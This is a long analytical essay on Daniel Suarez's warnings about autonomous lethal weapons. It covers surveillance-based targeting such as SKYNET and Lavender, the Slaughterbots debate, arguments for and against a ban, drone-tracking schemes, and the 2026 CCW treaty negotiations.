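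Phone records make the first step easier, since each call already links two people. Suarez also mentioned location data, email, social media and financial transactions. He concluded that people in high-tech societies were more exposed to robotic weapons than people in poor ones, because they were "more visible to machines than any people in history". Borders would offer little protection to someone who criticised a distant government.

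Spy agencies were already doing some of this. In 2015 The Intercept published a 2012 National Security Agency presentation about SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. It picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, among others. A journalist who interviews militants has many of the same contacts and makes many of the same journeys as a courier. The presentation labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Nothing indicates that the United States attacked him.

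The best-documented case of a machine-generated list leading to strikes is Israel's war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. It used information such as whether a person was in a chat group with a known militant. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent and often spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consulted.

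A person approved each name, and other people planned and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But most of Suarez's second route requires only the list, which a government could give to a pilot or a police squad instead of a robot. In the known cases, the people on the lists lived in Pakistan and Gaza, not in the rich countries Suarez had in mind, and powerful foreign states had collected their data.

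A robot would make the most difference in assassinations that now require the killers to travel. When Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, Turkish investigators identified a team of 15 from flights, passports and security cameras. A robot might leave a much smaller data trail.

Killing a group's hubs may not destroy it. Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which states killed or captured leaders of armed groups, and found that this did not make the groups more likely to collapse overall. Bryan Price, using different data and methods, found in 2012 that terrorist groups that lost a leader did end sooner. Jordan found that younger and smaller groups were more vulnerable, which fits Suarez's example of a movement caught early. Suarez had also told Wakefield that drone strikes seemed to create more enemies than they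 eliminated. That is compatible with his claim about hubs if people rally only against a killer they can name, but a movement might well blame its own government for an anonymous attack.

### *Slaughterbots* and weapons that never miss

The eight-minute film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, dramatised almost the same scenario. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. In the film, a company boss presents palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. He boasts that data, even a hashtag, can identify the enemy. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill members of Congress and student activists.

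Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, replied that armies could jam, shoot down or net small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and three co-authors answered that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch any number of them. The explosive charge was realistic. A Swiss government centre tested three grams of shaped explosive on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

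Most of that dispute was about mass killing, which Suarez's argument does not depend on. A government can put nets and jammers around its ministries, but the organiser of a new movement has no such protection and has to appear in public. A few dozen successful attacks might frighten off everyone else.

Scharre also said that the drones in the film were "fairly discriminate", meaning that they hit the people they were sent to kill. Such accuracy would address much of the humanitarian concern about civilians, but Suarez thinks it makes matters worse. He told Wakefield that precision weapons and constant surveillance could let a regime remove the few people who could organise its overthrow. The death toll might be too low to cause international outrage, and millions would go on living under the regime.

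Heyns's objection from human dignity would also hold if autonomous weapons were perfectly accurate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the same point in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that letting algorithms decide to kill crosses a moral red line and that better technology cannot change this. Her objection concerns what the weapon does to its victim, while Suarez worried that the people left alive would learn not to speak out.

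### Few hands or many

Suarez said that autonomous weapons would concentrate power "in too few hands". But he also said that anonymous war would arm gangs, companies and rich individuals, and could create "a landscape of rival warlords". These sound like two different outcomes, dictatorship and its breakdown.

Autonomous weapons could spread to many groups and still concentrate power in few hands, because a country could have more armed groups than before, each answering to fewer people. Feudal Europe, Suarez's starting point, similarly had many lords and gave most people no say. On this reading, the "too few unseen hands" in his final phrase are few because each owner needs hardly any followers, and unseen because nobody can trace the weapon. An attack harms public politics whether it comes from a president or a drug cartel.

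The phrase leaves open who would win, though. George Orwell argued in 1945 that expensive weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despotism, while cheap ones such as rifles give ordinary people a chance. By his rule, dictators should worry about $500 killer drones at least as much as dissidents should. Suarez could answer that each rifle needs a person to fire it, so an uprising with rifles needs popular support, whereas a rich man with a warehouse of autonomous drones needs none. Research on AI-enabled coups includes this possibility. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Tom Davidson, who has co-written some of this research, discussed private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces as well as plotters who subvert existing ones.

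So far the spread is much easier to see than the concentration. Scharre described the Islamic State's homemade armed drones in Iraq and Syria in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan for days. The city was the Sudanese government's wartime capital, and the army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting. That August a drone attack destroyed a police helicopter in Colombia and 13 officers died. The government blamed dissidents from the former FARC guerrilla army. Private companies are involved too. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Haiti had hired Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, and that his team was operating armed drones against gangs.

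The harm to civilians is large. The UN attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones, according to NPR, although both sides there use them. NPR also reported that humans remain in control for now, so these groups gained their new power without lethal autonomy. Most of them also still depend on followers. The Rapid Support Forces, for example, have tens of thousands of fighters and need them to hold towns.

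Autonomy could change that as it becomes cheaper. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or make some autonomous weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that AI could help armed groups with no shared ideology find each other and combine their abilities in attacks that none could carry out alone. A group with very few members could use such weapons to kill a mayor or empty a town square. To govern the town afterwards, it would still need people willing to cooperate, as every armed group has so far.

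## The proposed ban and the tracking of drones

Suarez wanted "a global ban on the development and deployment of killer robots" soon, because he said a devastating attack could make states rush to adopt such weapons before thinking about the consequences. In the discussion that TED filmed afterwards, he was more hopeful about the effects of an attack. He said it might make the attacker a pariah, and that an attack on the United States would put the problem on the front page there. Both predictions could be right, since a government frightened by an attack could adopt such weapons while also negotiating a ban.

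### The precedents

Suarez told the audience that the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, "while imperfect", had "largely worked".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. Enforcement is possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes a large plant, and international inspectors can measure what the plant produces. An autonomous drone needs a small airframe, a camera and a processor, all of which shops sell to civilians, so inspectors would have no rare component to track.

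The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match. It forbids states to develop or stockpile a whole class of weapons, even though laboratories that could make them also make vaccines. But nobody inspects those laboratories under the convention, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme until its last years. Much of the treaty's success is probably due to generals having little use for a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own troops. Autonomous weapons do not have these drawbacks. Suarez said that they "will almost certainly be used", which supports the case for a ban but also raises doubt that it would hold.

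In the discussion he added the ban on blinding lasers to his precedents. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons widely. Nobody can list the horrors of laser blinding, he said, because people sat down and agreed not to do it. This is his best precedent because it shows that states can ban a weapon in advance, but the ban is narrower than the one he wanted. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not to develop them, and it does not ban range-finders or other military lasers.

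Suarez conceded that drones differ from blinding lasers because they have civilian uses. Ordinary lasers do too, so the protocol bans only laser weapons designed to blind, not laser technology in general. A ban based on design purpose is harder to apply to autonomy, which may be only a software setting. For example, an inspector who examined South Korea's Super aEgis II gun would not know whether it still required the operator's password the next day.

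### States and groups that would ignore a ban

A translator who joined the discussion by Skype said he had found websites claiming that a 3D printer could make most of a drone's parts. He expected small groups to have drones soon, so he did not think a convention would be enough and wanted something broader and "more Internet-based". When Suarez asked what that might be, the translator said he had hoped Suarez would know.

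Suarez mostly accepted the objection. He said that a legal framework was "just the beginning" and was partly meant to change how people thought, so that they would see a danger to popular government and not just impressive machines. He called the framework the best he could come up with.

Suarez could have defended the treaty more strongly. The 1997 landmine ban did not stop insurgents from making their own mines, but it almost ended the legal trade between states. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would not stop an individual from building one with a 3D printer. It could still keep arms companies from selling tested weapons by the thousand, which is the kind of supply a repressive government would need.

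States that ignored the ban would be a bigger problem. Suarez said that autocracies and criminal organisations would "undoubtedly" automate war, and he ended by asking that killer robots remain fiction "for democracies at least". He had taken a similar position in 2012, when he told Wakefield that democratic nations should not let weapons kill people by algorithm. He predicted that they would be most tempted to do so in retaliation for an enemy's use of such weapons on them.

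In ordinary arms control, each party gives up a weapon because the others do, so asking only one side to hold back makes little sense. It makes more sense if, as Suarez argues, an army of obedient machines endangers democracy in the country that owns it, because that country then has a reason to refuse one whatever its enemies do. Refusing may still be too dangerous for a country under threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all democracies, have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) listed such withdrawals among the difficulties facing the talks on autonomous weapons.

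### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman had published *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* in April 2013, two weeks before the campaign's public launch. They argued that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be unworkable and might also lead to civilian deaths.

Their practical objection is that weapons become autonomous by small steps. They imagined an armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it points out a threat and a soldier decides whether to shoot. In a later version it shoots unless the soldier vetoes the attack. Later still it shoots by itself and asks permission only when it expects harm to civilians above a certain level. A treaty would have to draw a line somewhere in this sequence, and it would often be hard to tell whether the human still had enough of a role. The terminal guidance on Ukrainian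 drones, which takes over after the pilot has marked a target, suggests that they were right about how the technology would develop. Gradual development alone doesn't rule out a treaty, since laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as a car's speed.

Their moral objection starts from the possibility that machines will aim better than frightened soldiers. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic later that year, they wrote that it would be morally wrong not to seek such gains and "especially pernicious" to ban the research before anyone knew what it could offer.

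They also answered four arguments for a ban:

- Some advocates said that no machine could ever obey the laws of war. Anderson and Waxman replied that nobody knows enough about future technology to say so.
- To the claim that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself, they answered that what matters is how well the weapon performs, and that people who come to trust driverless cars may change their minds about weapons.
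- On accountability, they thought that critics put too much faith in trials of individuals, because the laws of war mostly work by holding a whole side responsible for how it plans and fights.
- Critics also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if it cost fewer lives. Anderson and Waxman objected that withholding protection for this reason uses soldiers and civilians as hostages to put pressure on politicians.

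Suarez's main argument is not on the list. The closest item is the fear of easier wars, but the reply about hostages does not answer his argument. That reply assumes that better aim spares people who would otherwise die, whereas Suarez was thinking of a government that targets its own critics.

Anderson and Waxman wanted states to review each new weapon under existing law, share more about how they conducted these reviews, and let common standards develop, rather than adopt a treaty. They expected responsible states to start with simple rules, for example that a weapon may not fire if it detects any human within a set distance of the target. A ban limited to weapons that hunt people would still allow such a weapon, so the two sides were closer than one might assume from the phrase "killer robots".

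Their plan relied on the United States to lead, and they admitted that others might not follow. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", they wrote, and they expected someone, perhaps in China or Russia, to sell a weapon that shot at anyone firing, without regard for bystanders. Informal standards would not restrain that seller any better than a treaty would. Anderson (2017) later asked why states were rushing to regulate "merely hypothetical" weapons when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, even though those weapons already existed. With the Russian V2U drone, autonomous weapons are no longer hypothetical.

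### Robots against robots

Suarez changed his mind about defence between 2012 and 2013. In the interview with Wakefield he made an exception for autonomous drones that targeted only other drones, because he thought countries would need them to defend themselves. After the talk, a translator asked whether democracies should try to make their defences as good as the attackers'. Suarez said he had first thought that democracies needed the best robotic drones for defence, but had come to think this "a bad way to go". He thought the technology favoured attack so heavily that defence was untenable, and that the best defence was not to build such drones. He still accepted that machines could detect or snare a drone, as long as a human decided whether to destroy it.

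He also rejected the idea that robots might fight each other and spare everyone else. He said each side would try to get around its opponent's drones and harm the opponent's leaders and citizens.

Suarez's earlier position was easier to defend. If attackers have the advantage, a country that gives up armed defence remains exposed to anyone who keeps weapons for attack. A machine that shoots down other machines also gives its owner little power over people, and guns such as C-RAM must fire too quickly for their operators to make a considered decision. His later rule is easier to follow against slower targets. Since 2025, Ukrainian crews have chased Russian Shahed drones with cheap interceptor drones, usually with a pilot in control for most of the flight.

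### The tracking scheme

Suarez expected some people to arm civilian drones even if it was illegal, and he did not want to "militarise your entire society" to stop them. He proposed what he called an immune system. Each robot would carry an identity code, burned in at the factory and cryptographically signed so that a receiver could check that it was genuine. Anyone could download an app showing the drones and autonomous vehicles nearby, "both right now and historically". Local authorities would run sensors and unarmed "civic drones" to find machines without a valid code and alert people. In high-security areas, the civic drones might snare an intruding drone and drag it to a bomb-disposal site.

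Suarez had described an earlier version to Wakefield, with registration, visible markings and a web page instead of an app. Both versions followed the principle that no robot should have an expectation of privacy in a public place.

The United States has since adopted part of this tracking proposal. The Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule, which most drone pilots have had to follow since September 2023, requires a drone to broadcast an identity number, its position and speed, and the location of its operator or take-off point. Anyone close enough can pick up the signal with a phone, but only the authorities can connect the number to a registered owner.

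The rule gives the public much less than Suarez proposed. The broadcasts are short-range radio signals, and the agency dropped its original plan to send the data over the internet as well, so there is no national map or public history. The rule does not require a cryptographic signature, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there. Military aircraft and recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt, and home-built drones have an identity only if their builders add one.

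An assassin would leave the transmitter out. Suarez's scheme allows for that, because a drone that doesn't identify itself should stand out once all the lawful ones do. Something else would still have to detect it, though, and since he expected autonomous weapons to send few radio signals, a city would need radar, cameras or microphones. Ukraine has built a network of thousands of microphones that detects Shahed engines and directs gun crews towards them, which is close to his idea of machines that warn people. But a Shahed is as loud as a moped, and a small electric drone in a busy street would be much harder to hear.

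The scheme also conflicts with Suarez's warning earlier in the talk that location data makes citizens easy to target. A public record of every autonomous vehicle's movements would show where its passengers live and whom they visit. Tracking can endanger drone pilots as well. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using AeroScope, a detection system made by the drone company DJI, to find the people flying Ukrainian drones. Restricting the data to the police would protect people from stalkers and foreign armies, but not from their own government if it is repressive.

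### From a total ban to two tiers

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only to discuss autonomous weapons for four days the following May. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016 and adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding what sort of instrument it would be.

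Meanwhile the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, dropped its demand for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. By the end of 2019 it was proposing a treaty that would prohibit some of them and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a similar position in 2021. ICRC (2026) calls this a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or that target people and restrict the others. The change allowed for systems such as anti-missile guns, which few armies would give up.

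In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked states to negotiate a binding instrument within one year, based on the experts' draft. It also wanted them to add a ban on anti-personnel systems, which the draft lacked.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had the same complaint. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would forbid weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Unlike these, a bus carrying soldiers may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

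The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. American and Russian delegates had first deleted or weakened provisions that many other states supported, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

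The CCW's members review the convention about every five years, and their seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

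The large numbers that supporters could cite measure different things. The number of states willing to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the UN vote in October, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure from the middle of the conference.

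| States | What they supported | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's running tally of all countries | August |
| Over 70, including 66 CCW members | Negotiations based on the experts' draft | August |
| 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding | 29 October |
| 98 | A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count midway through the conference | November |

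The largest figure therefore represents the weakest commitment. Only five countries voted against the UN resolution: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Suarez had hoped that an American policy would "set the stage for global action".

Both governments preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The CCW decides by consensus, so either government could block a treaty there by itself. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak.

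Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced changes to the wording over the last two days. A clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday a compromise text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations. Both phrases had been removed by half past three.

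States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners were right to be harsher, because the new mandate allows two more years of work but still lets Russia and the United States veto the result.

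### What Suarez asked for and what is on offer

Suarez wanted states to stop developing and deploying machines that select and kill people. The July draft, before the Americans and Russians cut it down, would have required human judgement and control, thorough testing, and effects that a commander could anticipate and limit. A drone that reliably finds and kills one named dissident might meet the requirements for testing and effects, and a secret policeman could supply the human judgement.

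The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover both the development and the use of most of the weapons in the talk. One of the ICRC's reasons, close to Suarez's own, is that police forces may also use such weapons once armies have them. But the CCW governs armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless a CCW protocol had a wider scope, it would not apply to a government that kills its critics in peacetime.

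Supporters have two ways around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a protocol in writing, and if at least 65 members agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots pointed to this route in August, when 66 members had already said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not stop such a treaty, but they would not have to join it, and they never joined the other two treaties.
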